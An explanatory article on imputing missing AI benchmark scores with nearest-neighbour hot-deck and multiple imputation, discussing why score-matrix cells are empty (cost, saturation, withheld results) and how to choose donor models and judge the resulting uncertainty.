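# Filling unrun cells in AI evaluation tables with nearest-neighbour hot-deck imputation, and whether multiple imputation gives honest uncertainty

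## The score matrix, its empty cells and what a filled table is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for AI models, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage it gets right. People who compare models collect these scores in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Most of the cells are empty, because nobody runs every model on every test and developers do not publish every result. The term "unrun cell" covers both kinds of gap, so it includes cells where the model was run but the score was never published.

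Statisticians call filling such gaps imputation. Hot-deck imputation, an old and simple form, fills a gap with a value observed on a similar case in the same dataset. For a score matrix, that means copying the score of a similar model. The method is easy to carry out and explain, but it has one serious weakness. A low score may be the reason a cell is empty, in which case the models with scores may be poor stand-ins for those without.

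The scores in this small matrix are invented.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 80 | 56 |
| B | 88 | 70 | 78 | (unrun) |
| C | 64 | 48 | 61 | 30 |
| D | 60 | (unrun) | 63 | 34 |

Model B lacks a score for agent tasks. On each of the three benchmarks that both have scores for, A is two points from B, while C and D are at least 15 points away. A is therefore the donor, and B, the recipient, gets A's score of 56. In the same way, D's empty coding cell is filled with C's 48. When several models are about equally close, they form a donor pool, and the analyst draws one of them at random. Andridge and Little's *A Review of Hot Deck Imputation for Survey Non-response* (2010) traces the name to the deck of computer punch cards that held the donors' data, which was "hot" because the machine was currently processing it. The US Census Bureau developed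 the classic procedure for missing answers in the income supplement of its Current Population Survey, which dates from 1947. According to the National Research Council's *The 2000 Census* (2004), the Bureau had used variants of it in five consecutive censuses. The method appeals to survey offices because every filled value came from a real respondent and nobody has to fit a model of incomes first. Andridge and Little add that it is still far from free of assumptions, since someone must choose what counts as "similar".

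### Four questions for one table

An estimand is the quantity the analyst wants to learn. In a score matrix it may be a single cell (B's score on agent tasks), a model's composite (the average across its row), a benchmark's mean over all models, or a ranking. Suppose B's true agent score is 36, so the score copied from its donor is 20 points too high. B's composite is then 73 instead of 68. The benchmark's mean is 44 instead of 39, which is further from the truth than the 40 obtained by averaging only the three real scores. B is second on the composite with either value, but the copied score creates a false tie between A and B in the agent column. D's missing coding score matters more for the ranking. With the borrowed 48, D's composite is 51.25 and C's is 50.75, so any true coding score under 46 would put C ahead.

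Each of these quantities needs its own error bar. The interval for a single cell has to cover the scores that one model might plausibly get on one test, and adding rows to the table will never shrink it to zero. A composite averages several cells, which reduces the error, but the errors in a row tend to have the same sign. One donor may supply many of the cells, and a model that is weaker than its donor on one unrun test is probably weaker on others. Treating those errors as independent makes the composite's interval too narrow.

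The uncertainty in a benchmark's mean score over "all models" depends on which models that includes. If it includes only the models in the table, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the empty cells, and a complete table would leave only the noise of the test. If the models in the table represent a wider population, the mean also has sampling error.

Rankings have no natural plus-or-minus, so it is more useful to know how often D beats C across the plausible fills. Predicting cells accurately also does not reliably put models in the right order. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, hid known scores and predicted them from the rest of a public score matrix. Their median error was 4.6 points, but the predictions correctly ordered only 83.8% of model pairs on the same benchmark. That rose to 92.1% for pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

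Survey statisticians built the hot deck for only some of these uses. Andridge and Little state that surveys aim to estimate population quantities such as means and correlations, and that imputation in surveys does not try to predict each missing value as accurately as possible. Estimating a benchmark's mean fits that purpose well, but predicting only B's agent score does not.

### Noise in a test and ignorance of a test

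Measured scores are uncertain too. If the agent benchmark has 200 tasks that behave like independent draws from a larger pool, A's 56% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 / 200}$, or about 3.5 points, and a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 63%. Scores also vary when the same test is run again, because models generate their answers partly at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put this variation at 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts. They put the variation between different harnesses, the software that presents the questions and marks the answers, at more than 5 points.

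The interval from 49 to 63 describes how precisely 200 tasks measure A's ability, so B's true score of 36 can lie far outside it without the interval being wrong. Running A on more tasks would narrow the interval but give no more information about B. Because B never took the test, the uncertainty about its score depends on how closely models that agree on maths, coding and science also agree on agent tasks. A filled cell contains both this uncertainty and the noise from the donor's own test, which is copied along with the score. The analyst also has to decide whether the cell should represent the result of one run or the model's long-run accuracy, and under which harness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their predictions extrapolate from a public record of mixed settings and do not represent what a controlled re-test would give.

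### One fill or several

Analysing a filled table as if every score had been measured understates the uncertainty. In the matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed, 84 models share 133 benchmarks, and the average benchmark has about 20 real scores. For a rough calculation, assume that the models are a random sample from a wider population and that the gaps fall purely by chance, which is the most favourable assumption about why cells are empty. If the other 64 cells in a column are filled with random draws from the 20 real scores, standard software divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{84}$, although only 20 scores were measured. Its standard error for the mean is then less than half of what it should be, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about six times in ten.

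Official statistics have long had this fault. Andridge and Little report that the Current Population Survey continued to estimate variance with methods meant for complete data. The National Research Council found that no product from the 2000 census long form, a detailed questionnaire sent to a sample of households, accounted for the variance from unanswered items.

Multiple imputation was developed to fix this defect of the hot deck. Van Buuren's *Historic overview* recounts that in 1977 Fritz Scheuren, working on a joint project of the Social Security Administration and the Census Bureau, saw that nobody could properly calculate the variance of the hot-decked incomes and asked the statistician Donald Rubin what to do instead. Rubin proposed filling the table several times with different random draws, running the same analysis on each copy and averaging the results. The ordinary sampling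 variance within one filled copy is the within-imputation variance. The variance of the result from copy to copy is the between-imputation variance, which measures the uncertainty due to the missing values. Rubin later supplied formulas that combine the two into the total uncertainty.

A strict nearest-neighbour fill would give B the same 56 from A every time, so repeated fills have to be drawn from a pool. Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, explains that drawing from the observed cases as though they were the whole distribution still gives standard errors that are too small, because another set of observed cases would have made a different pool. Rubin called imputation proper when it also reflects this second uncertainty. Murray stresses that a set of fills is proper only for a particular estimand and a particular assumption about how the gaps arose, so the same fills may give a valid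 interval for a benchmark's mean but not for a ranking.

The assumption about the gaps is the harder part. Between-imputation variance grows as the eligible donors' scores spread out. If all the donors are stronger than the recipient by a similar amount, their scores will be close together, and the interval will be narrow and wrong.

### Three ways for cells to be empty

The standard vocabulary for this problem goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Here $Y$ is the complete table, including the unseen scores, and $M$ is the pattern of full and empty cells. The key question is how the probability of $M$ depends on $Y$.

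Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) if that probability is the same whatever $Y$ contains, as when a laboratory can afford to run only a tenth of the cells and picks them by lottery. They are missing at random (MAR), a misleading name, if the probability of the pattern may depend on the observed scores but, given those, not on the missing ones. Suppose a research group runs the agent benchmark more often on models with high coding scores, and every coding score is in the table. Models with high coding scores will then be over-represented in the agent column. But among models with equal coding scores, those with an agent result do not differ systematically on agent tasks from those without, so a donor matched on coding score is suitable.

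Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if, after accounting for everything observed, which cells are empty still depends on the unseen scores. This is true of B if its developer ran the agent test and left a score of 36 out of the release notes, but would have published a 58. Scores can also be MNAR when nobody has hidden a result. Suppose the research group chose its models by coding scores that never reached the table. Because coding and agent ability go together, the empty cells will tend to belong to weaker models. Whether scores are MAR therefore depends partly on which columns the analyst has.

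The National Research Council applies the same three cases to a hot deck, with commuting distance as the missing item. Under MCAR, any respondent's distance can fill the gap and the average stays unbiased. Under MAR given income, the donor must have the same income. If people with very long commutes tend not to answer, and nothing else in the data predicts commute length, there may be no way to correct the bias. Real gaps are usually a mixture, and the Council says that matching on good variables then removes much, but not all, of the bias. It adds that the remaining bias is often impossible to measure without collecting more data.

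Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that writers had been using "MAR" for two different conditions. Rubin's version requires that, given the observed scores, the pattern of missing cells that actually arose be equally probable whatever the missing scores are. The stronger version requires this of every pattern that could have arisen. They also note that Rubin's 1976 paper does not contain the term "missing completely at random" (MCAR). Rubin paired MAR with a condition called "observed at random", and the two together amount to MCAR for the pattern that arose.

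MAR earns its importance through ignorability, the condition under which an analyst can leave the cause of the gaps out of the calculation. Let $f_\theta(y)$ be the distribution of scores, with unknown parameters $\theta$ such as benchmark means, and let $\phi$ be the parameters that govern which cells get a score. The likelihood of everything observed, scores and pattern $m$ together, is an integral over the missing scores:

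$$\int f_\theta(y)\,\Pr(m \mid y, \phi)\,dy_{\text{mis}} \;=\; \Pr(m \mid y_{\text{obs}}, \phi)\int f_\theta(y)\,dy_{\text{mis}}$$

The equality holds under MAR because the probability of the pattern does not vary with the missing scores, so it can move outside the integral. The remaining integrand depends only on $\theta$. Rubin also required $\theta$ and $\phi$ to be distinct, so that knowing one does not restrict the other. This condition would fail if, for example, the rate at which laboratories run a benchmark were a fixed function of its true average difficulty. The pattern of gaps would then be evidence about the scores.

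This result applies to likelihood and Bayesian inference from the one observed table. Coverage is a different kind of property, because it describes how often intervals contain the truth over many repetitions. Seaman and colleagues show that likelihood-based intervals keep their coverage when the stronger version of MAR holds. They also worry that people take "ignorable" to mean they can forget that data are missing. The analyst can ignore why cells are empty, but the empty cells still widen the interval, as the column with 20 real scores showed.

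### How empty real tables are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research gathered public scores from release posts, technical reports and leaderboards in May 2026 and updated the collection in August. They also rebuilt matrices from HELM, a public leaderboard of language models, and Every Eval Ever, a large pool of published results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues used data held by the research group Epoch AI to place models on a common scale of ability.

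| Collection | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2026, unfiltered | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| Microsoft, May 2026, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| Microsoft, August 2026, filtered | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |
| HELM, filtered | 83 | 207 | 9,776 | 56.9% |
| Every Eval Ever, filtered | 653 | 498 | 24,879 | 7.7% |
| Epoch AI, 2025, filtered | 179 | 38 | 1,324 | 19.5% |

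The fill rate depends partly on which models and benchmarks the analyst keeps. The 23.3% matrix keeps models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. Raising those limits to 20 and 12 gives a matrix of 41 models and 69 benchmarks that is 47.8% full, but reduces the number of scores from 2,604 to 1,353. Ho and colleagues likewise dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Such filters also change the estimand, because a mean "over all models" becomes a mean over heavily tested models.

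The filtered Microsoft matrix of May 2026 is 77% empty, a rate that surveys rarely face. *Sex-dependent predictors of binge drinking among males and females in North Dakota*, which used a hot deck for household income, described 16% missing incomes as a high rate. The National Research Council cautioned that the methods in the literature suit moderate nonresponse and are not meant for rates of about 30% or more. It is also hard to defend the assumption that the matrix's cells are missing completely at random (MCAR), because popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos observe.

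No published study appears to have applied a multiply imputed hot deck to a table of AI scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared twelve ways of predicting missing scores, and the one most like a hot deck averages the scores of the models most similar to the target. Andridge and Little do not count averaging as a hot deck, because the imputed value is not an observed one. Using a multiply imputed hot deck here therefore means applying a survey method in a new setting, where the gaps are far larger than those it was designed for and the people who decide which scores to publish have often seen them first.

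## Why a cell was never run or never published

Models with a score on a benchmark may be stronger or weaker than those without one, depending on why the cells are empty. Scores taken from donors will be too high in the first case and too low in the second. Matching corrects this bias only if the table records what drove the decision to run the benchmark or publish the score.

### Cost, access and attention

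Evaluators usually pay for each token of text, so the cost of a test depends on the model's price and how much it writes. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work on the Earth and natural hazards, lists the cost of testing ten models, from $43 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to $3,272 for Claude Fable 5. The five most expensive models scored highest, between 76 and 85. A group unwilling to spend more than $1,000 on any model would have missed all five, and its best donor would have been DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 73.5. When price causes the gap, donors are therefore likely to score too low. Prices are public, but they are a poor guide to scores among cheaper models. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44 and scored 38 points more than GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $381. Scores on other benchmarks are a better basis for matching.

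The cost of running a cell can also depend on the score it would have received. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, running nine models cost $125,606, and 61.8% of that went on failed runs. That is about $57 per failure and $28 per success, though the comparison is rough because the models' prices differ. An evaluator who stops when the bill grows too large will tend to stop on models that are failing. The donors left in the column are then too strong to stand in for the missing models, and public tables rarely record an abandoned run.

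These costs limit who can run tests. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, cite a cost of $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes such costs as prohibitive for academic groups and credits them with the rise of private testing firms. Lack of access can also prevent testing. When Epoch AI wanted to test three compute-heavy systems on very hard mathematics, none had an API. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its staff used the web apps and graded the answers by hand. A group unwilling to do this would have left the cells empty, probably for models stronger than most of the donors.

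Evaluators' preference for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, has the opposite effect. Epoch AI says in the FAQ for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, that it concentrates on plausibly frontier models. Weaker models therefore have fewer scores, and an unmatched donor will be too strong. The surplus of popular models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos noted fits this pattern, though popularity is not the same as ability. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that outside evaluators mostly tested American models, followed by Chinese ones. They attributed this mainly to popularity, but noted that reliable usage figures for closed models are hard to get. An analyst can use the other columns to match on ability, but usually has no column for popularity.

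Sometimes the rule for choosing models is public. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI corrected a faulty problem and then re-ran it only on models that had scored over 10% on the benchmark. That rule depends only on recorded scores, so the uncollected answers are missing at random (MAR) once the analyst matches on the earlier score.

### Dates and ceilings

A cell may be empty because the developer withdrew the model before the benchmark appeared. Whether this happens depends on the model's withdrawal date and the benchmark's release date. Retired models are usually weaker than current ones, so unmatched donors are too strong. Both dates are often public, and among models of the same age and ability, there is little reason for the gap to depend on the unseen score. However, tables seldom include this information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*,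 built a database of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks with a field for whether each is active, deprecated or superseded. Filling in the field is voluntary, and its completion rate was 0.0%.

Whether a model is retired can depend on its performance. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers. Under the policy quoted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if more than three providers offered better-scoring models for the same price or less. The same paper counted 205 models that had silently stopped appearing in votes, compared with 47 officially listed as retired. Losing access to models also leaves gaps in tables that were meant to be complete. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) lacks 47,521 of about 1.1 million model-question results, partly because some model versions had become unavailable.

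For a model released last week, imputation probably makes the opposite error and gives scores that are too low. Developers report most frontier scores themselves, and independent checks follow weeks to months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). Until then, the available donors are older and probably too weak, so waiting may be better than imputing.

Strong models may also lack scores on benchmarks that have become too easy. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared Indian models with four leading ones in August 2026. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had no reported score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6 and 98.6 on them. If it served as the donor for Claude Opus 5, the borrowed scores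 would probably be too low, but by no more than 9.4 and 1.4 points, because both tests have a maximum of 100. The relevant variable is general ability, which newer benchmarks measure. Agarwal and Jain warn that a developer may drop a saturated test because of cost or marketing, so saturation is a likely but unproven explanation.

### Low scores, expected or seen

Evaluators have little reason to pay for a test that they expect a model to fail almost entirely. Whether they run it therefore depends on their forecast of the score, which is almost never published. If the forecast rests on public results, matching on those results can account for it. If it rests on a private trial, the scores are missing not at random (MNAR), because the gap depends on information that only the evaluator has. Donors are then too strong and the imputed score is too high, though by no more than the donor's own score,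 because a percentage cannot fall below zero.

Evidence that developers withhold weak scores is mostly circumstantial. Agarwal and Jain found no scores for Indian models on ARC-AGI-3, where the best of the four leading models scored 30.2, or on four benchmarks of multi-step software work. They could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or the developers had not reported it. Developers do publish some weak results. Sarvam-105B has a published score of 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge on which Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7.

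Withholding a result after seeing it is a more serious problem for imputation, because the missing score itself drove the decision. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that developers may cherry-pick results, and that relying on their reports alone could bias its estimates. To reduce this bias, it adds its own runs and scores from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. This helps where a model has been tested independently, but Epoch focuses on frontier models, so it helps less with weaker ones. It is also unclear how much public tables depend on developers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in their text that roughly half of scores come from outside the model's own provider, but their chart of sources attributes about four in five to the provider.

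Developers can choose from many benchmarks when they report results. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 model releases from six companies over the year to October 21, 2026 and found results reported on 26 different public coding benchmarks. A missing result does not prove that the score was bad. In Agarwal and Jain's comparison, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software work, but Anthropic had published no scores for it on three other coding benchmarks.

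For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten representatives of model developers. One explained the lack of reporting on environmental impacts by saying that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". This shows that concern for reputation can determine what a company publishes, but not how often companies withhold capability scores.

The best-documented case of unpublished scores on a capability leaderboard is Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that providers could publish only their best variant's score. To test how much a second attempt could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received 1,069 and 1,052 rating points, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059.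 Their simulation of the advantage is less convincing because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, and it put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also promised to label scores "provisional" when a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. A companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates picking a variant that is really better, which a benchmark should help with, from picking one that was lucky in the votes. Only luck makes the published score misleading as a donor's score, and LMArena's argument that new votes reduce its effect is sound.

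LMArena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this ignored the rejected variants, from whose results the public could learn how well a company builds models. An analyst with a row for one of those variants would naturally choose the released sibling as the donor, but that sibling may have been released because it scored higher. If so, the imputed scores would be too high even if the sibling's own score is accurate.

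Some results stay private because they are dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers leave hazardous details of chemical and biological tests out of public reports and show them to an independent body instead. Withheld scores are therefore not always low, and if a developer withheld one because it was alarmingly high, ordinary donor models would be too weak and the imputed score would be too low.

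### Tests that do not apply

A text-only model cannot be scored on a test of image understanding, so there is no missing value to estimate. The cell should stay empty, and the benchmark's mean should exclude the model. Agarwal and Jain mark Varya, an Indian system that generates video, "not applicable" rather than zero on tests of answering questions about video. A buyer who needs image understanding may reasonably give a text-only model zero, but that applies a scoring rule for a different estimand rather than imputing a missing value.

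A model that refuses some questions on safety grounds has still taken the test, and the benchmark's rules should specify how to score those refusals. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals among the causes of completely random gaps, and safety triggers among the causes of gaps that depend on the unseen value. It is safer to treat refusals as gaps that depend on the unseen value, because they cluster on particular questions and models.

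### A reason code for every empty cell

A column may contain gaps left by strong models that have outgrown the test and gaps left by weak models whose developers hid the result. One donor rule for both would underestimate the strong models and overestimate the weak ones. The errors might cancel in the benchmark's mean, but they would still distort the ranking. Giving each cell a reason code before imputing avoids this:

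1. Mark the tests that do not apply and set those cells aside.
2. For every other empty cell, check release notes, leaderboard policies, prices and dates. Assign a code (cost or access, frontier preference, retired model, saturated test, expected near-zero score, withheld result) only where there is evidence for it, and keep that evidence. Code the rest "unknown".
3. Impute each code separately. Donors come from filled cells, which have no code, so this means a separate rule for who may lend and a separate assumption about how the missing score differs from the donor's. Matching on ability and dates may be enough for a retired model. A withheld result also needs an assumed shift, usually downward.
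4. Treat unknown reasons as possibly MNAR. Fill those cells once as though matching were enough, then again with lower and higher values.

A cell may need two codes, because it stays empty only if the developer published no score and no outsider did either. For example, a developer may have hidden a poor score on a test that independent groups could not afford to run. The analyst should then use the less favourable code, "withheld", because the developer's decision still depended on the score, whatever the outsiders could afford. Outsiders seldom provide a second source, since Reuel and colleagues found in *Evaluation Cards* that only one party had reported the result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

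The first five cells below are real gaps. The last would have been a gap if a group had followed the $1,000 limit on EarthVerse, but its true score is known.

| Empty cell | What is known | Code | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, MMLU | Leading developers no longer report it; weaker models exceed 90 | Saturated test (probable) | Use the strongest donors and allow values up to 100 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic published no score; GPT-5.6 Sol has 88.8 | Unknown | Match on ability, then try lower and higher values |
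| Sarvam-105B, ARC-AGI-3 | No Indian score; best leading model has 30.2 | Unknown, perhaps near zero | Give a range from 0 to about 30 |
| Varya, Video-MME | It generates video; the test asks questions about video | Not applicable | Leave empty |
| An unreleased Meta variant, Chatbot Arena | Meta tested it; no public score | Withheld | Start from the released sibling and assume a lower score |
| Claude Fable 5, EarthVerse | Testing it costs $3,272 | Cost | Match on ability and expect donors to be too weak |

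In the last row, the best affordable donor would give a value of 73.5, while the true score is 85.0. The analyst can tell from the code that the fill is probably low, but still has no stronger donor to use.

Claude Opus 5's missing score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, shows why a cell that is empty for an unknown reason needs several fills. GPT-5.6 Sol is a natural donor, and Claude Opus 5's lead on SWE-bench Pro makes the resulting fill of 88.8 believable. Anthropic may prefer other benchmarks, or it may have seen a lower score and left it out. Lowering the fill by 10 points to allow for the second possibility gives 78.8. If Claude Opus 5 ranks above a rival at 88.8 but below it at 78.8, their order can't be determined from the public record.

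The most common code will often be "unknown". Agarwal and Jain use "not reported" for tests that nobody ran, results that nobody disclosed, strategic omissions and tests that did not apply, because they could not distinguish these cases using public sources.

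## Choosing the donor models

Once every empty cell has a reason code, the analyst has to decide which models can be donors for each cell. The most direct evidence that two models are alike is similar scores on the benchmarks both were run on.

### The matching procedure

To fill the cell for model $i$ on benchmark $b$, the analyst works through six steps:

1. Convert each percentage score $s$ to its logit, $\log\frac{s}{100-s}$. Leave scores without a fixed maximum, such as Chatbot Arena ratings, as they are.
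2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the measured scores.
3. For every model $j$ with a score on $b$, compute the root-mean-square distance

$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{ij}}\sum_{c}(x_{ic}-x_{jc})^2}$$

   where $x$ is a standardised score and the sum runs over the $n_{ij}$ benchmarks that both models have taken.

4. Drop every candidate that shares too few benchmarks with $i$ or lies beyond a maximum distance.
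5. Keep the $k$ nearest of those that remain. They form the donor pool.
6. Draw one donor at random and copy its original score on $b$ into the empty cell.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measure distance in the same way in Model-KNN, their averaging method, which uses the nearest 3, 5, 7 or 10 models.

The invented example below uses raw points, so it skips the first two steps. It also drops the minimum overlap requirement because Model Z has only two scores.

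| Model | First test | Second test | Third test | Distance from Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 70 | 40 | (unrun) | |
| A | 68 | 42 | 31 | 2.0 |
| B | 73 | 38 | 36 | 2.5 |
| C | 66 | 37 | 28 | 3.5 |
| D | 80 | 55 | 52 | 12.7 |
| E | 50 | 20 | 12 | 20.0 |

A differs from Z by two points on each test, so its distance is $\sqrt{(2^2+2^2)/2}=2.0$. With $k=3$ the pool is A, B and C, and Z receives 31, 36 or 28 with equal probability. On both tests, each model is at least as close to Z as the next one down the table, so rescaling the columns could not change the pool. Real tables are rarely ordered this consistently, which is why the first two steps matter.

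The logit stretches differences near 0 and 100. Moving from 96% to 98% halves a model's errors, while moving from 50% to 52% barely reduces them, and the first gap is about nine times as large in logits. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 have infinite logits, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos first move them slightly inwards. The transformation affects only the choice of donor. Andridge and Little point out that a copied value is the same whether or not the analyst took logarithms first, so nothing needs to be converted back.

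Without standardising, the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores would dominate the distance between models. But standardising exaggerates modest differences on a benchmark that evaluators ran only on strong models, because its scores bunch together and their standard deviation is small. Standardising also gives every column equal weight, so in a table with ten mathematics contests and one coding test, the distance depends mostly on mathematics.

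Statistics Canada's imputation system measures distance by ranking the values in each column and taking the largest difference in any single column, called the maximum deviation. This rules out a donor that matches well in every column but one. The Mahalanobis distance discounts columns that repeat each other, but it needs an estimate of how all the columns vary together, and a matrix with 84 models and 133 benchmarks has too few rows to provide that estimate.

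### Too little overlap, too much distance

A distance based on a few shared benchmarks is unreliable. Suppose that the scores of two unrelated models differ on each benchmark by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their distance will be under 3 points in about one pair in 12 if they share two benchmarks, but in only about one in 10,000 if they share ten. A nearest-neighbour search picks out these chance matches. Among 60 unrelated candidates that each share two benchmarks with the recipient, about five would look like close matches.

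In the filtered matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed, the average model has scores on 31 of 133 benchmarks. If those scores were scattered at random, two average models would share about seven benchmarks. Because scores cluster on popular tests, well-known models probably share more and obscure ones fewer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least five shared benchmarks when they chose peer models for an experiment in which GPT-5.5 predicted scores. That is a reasonable minimum, though a stricter one would be safer where enough candidate donors remain.

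A maximum distance excludes models that are among the $k$ nearest but still far away. In the example, a limit of 5 points keeps D and E out of Z's pool however large $k$ is. Morris, White and Royston (2014), in *Tuning multiple imputation by predictive mean matching and local residual draws*, describe an early example from the Current Population Survey. Statisticians imputing incomes first drew donors from the whole sample, disliked the results, and then accepted only donors whose predicted income was within $2,000 of the recipient's.

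A fixed limit can leave a recipient with no donor. Morris and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to take the two nearest cases whenever fewer than two qualify. This fills every cell, but the donors may be poor matches. In a score matrix, it is usually better to leave such a cell empty and report it as missing, because the models without donors tend to be the unusual ones that readers most want to know about.

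### Matching on scores or on covariates

A model released last week may have only two or three public scores, but its developer, release date and reasoning mode (whether it works through a problem at length before answering) are usually known. These facts, called covariates, can also be used to match models. The Gower distance combines numeric and categorical covariates. It divides each numeric difference by the column's range, scores each category 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and averages the results. *Social inequalities in patient-reported outcomes among older multimorbid patients* used it to find donors for missing incomes, and accepted only the 85.3% of patients with no gaps in the matching variables as donors. An equivalent rule would leave almost no donors in a score matrix. Among the gap-free blocks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report, the one with 13 benchmarks contains only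 six models.

Covariates also have missing values. Developers had disclosed parameter counts for only 25 of those 84 models, and outsiders usually have to estimate training compute. Matching exactly on several categories also quickly shrinks the pool of donors. According to Andridge and Little, one version of the Current Population Survey divided people by seven variables into 11,520 groups, and some groups contained people with missing incomes but no donors. The 84 models come from 13 developers, three of which have only one model each, so requiring donors to share the recipient's developer would leave those three models without donors.

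Andridge and Little explain when a covariate is worth matching on to estimate a mean. If the covariate predicts both the missing score and whether the cell is empty, matching on it reduces bias. If it predicts only the score, matching makes the estimate more precise but does not change the bias. If it predicts only whether the cell is empty, matching makes the estimate less precise without reducing bias.

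By this test, the developer is a doubtful matching variable once other scores are available. Companies have different publication habits, so the developer may well predict which cells are empty. But when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every other model from the same developer, their predictions did not get significantly worse at their threshold of 0.01, although one of two error measures came close ($p = 0.011$). The case for release date is stronger, because it affects which tests a model could have taken, and their predictions for the newest models improved when they trained on fairly recent models instead of the oldest ones. These experiments used a different prediction method, so they are only indirect evidence about donors. The case for reasoning mode is less clear. Reasoning models were easier to predict than others, but that does not show that they are the best donors for one another.

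### Predictive mean matching

An analyst can estimate the covariate weights from the data instead of choosing them by hand. Predictive mean matching fits a regression of the target benchmark on the covariates, using the models that have a score on it. It then predicts the target score for every model, including the recipient, and picks the donors whose predictions are closest to the recipient's. The filled value is still a donor's measured score. The regression is used only to measure similarity, and a covariate unrelated to the target gets a weight near zero. The Mahalanobis distance does not weight covariates by predictive power, and Andridge and Little warn that variables with little predictive power can distort it.

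In the example, regressing the third test on the first two gives them weights of 0.77 and 0.46, so a point on the first test counts about 1.7 times as much as a point on the second. The predicted score is 34.5 for Z, 33.9 for A, 35.9 for B, 30.1 for C, 49.2 for D and 9.9 for E, so the pool is again A, B and C. Five donors are far too few to trust those weights. Even a typical column with 20 scores can support only two or three predictors, and each must be available for every model. A model's average standardised score, release date and reasoning mode would be sensible choices.

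Survey data give moderate support to the method. Andridge and Little took blood pressure readings from a US health survey, deleted about a third of them at rates that depended on age, sex and ethnicity, and repeated this 1,000 times. Using only the remaining readings overstated the average diastolic pressure by 1.13 mmHg. Matching on groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity, or on predictions from seven variables, cut the error to less than 0.04 mmHg. Matching on predictions, known as predictive mean matching, gave slightly more precise estimates. The test was favourable because the variables that caused the gaps were all available for matching.

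Multiple imputation should account for uncertainty in the regression weights, so Morris and colleagues recommend predicting the recipient's score from randomly redrawn weights and the donors' scores from the fitted ones. The donor pool then changes from one filled table to the next. Their simulations also show that matching does not correct a badly wrong regression. When they fitted a straight line to a strongly curved relationship, the results could be severely biased even though every fill was a real observed value.

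All these versions share the assumption stated in van Buuren's textbook section *3.4 Predictive mean matching*, that the missing value has the same distribution as the observed values of the candidate donors. If a developer withheld a score because it was low, that assumption fails no matter how closely the donors match.

### How many donors

Seaman, Bartlett and White describe the trade-off in *Multiple imputation of missing covariates with non-linear effects and interactions* (2012). A very large $k$ makes the matching loose and biases the estimates, while a very small $k$ understates the standard errors, and both problems appear with Model Z.

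| $k$ | Donor scores | Average fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 31, 36, 28 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 31, 36, 28, 52 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 31, 36, 28, 52, 12 | 31.8 |

With one donor, Z always gets A's score of 31, including any luck in that score. With four, D's 52 raises the average fill by five points, although D is much stronger than Z. The average for $k=5$ looks sound only because the errors from D and E happen to cancel, and two draws in five would still give Z a score of 52 or 12.

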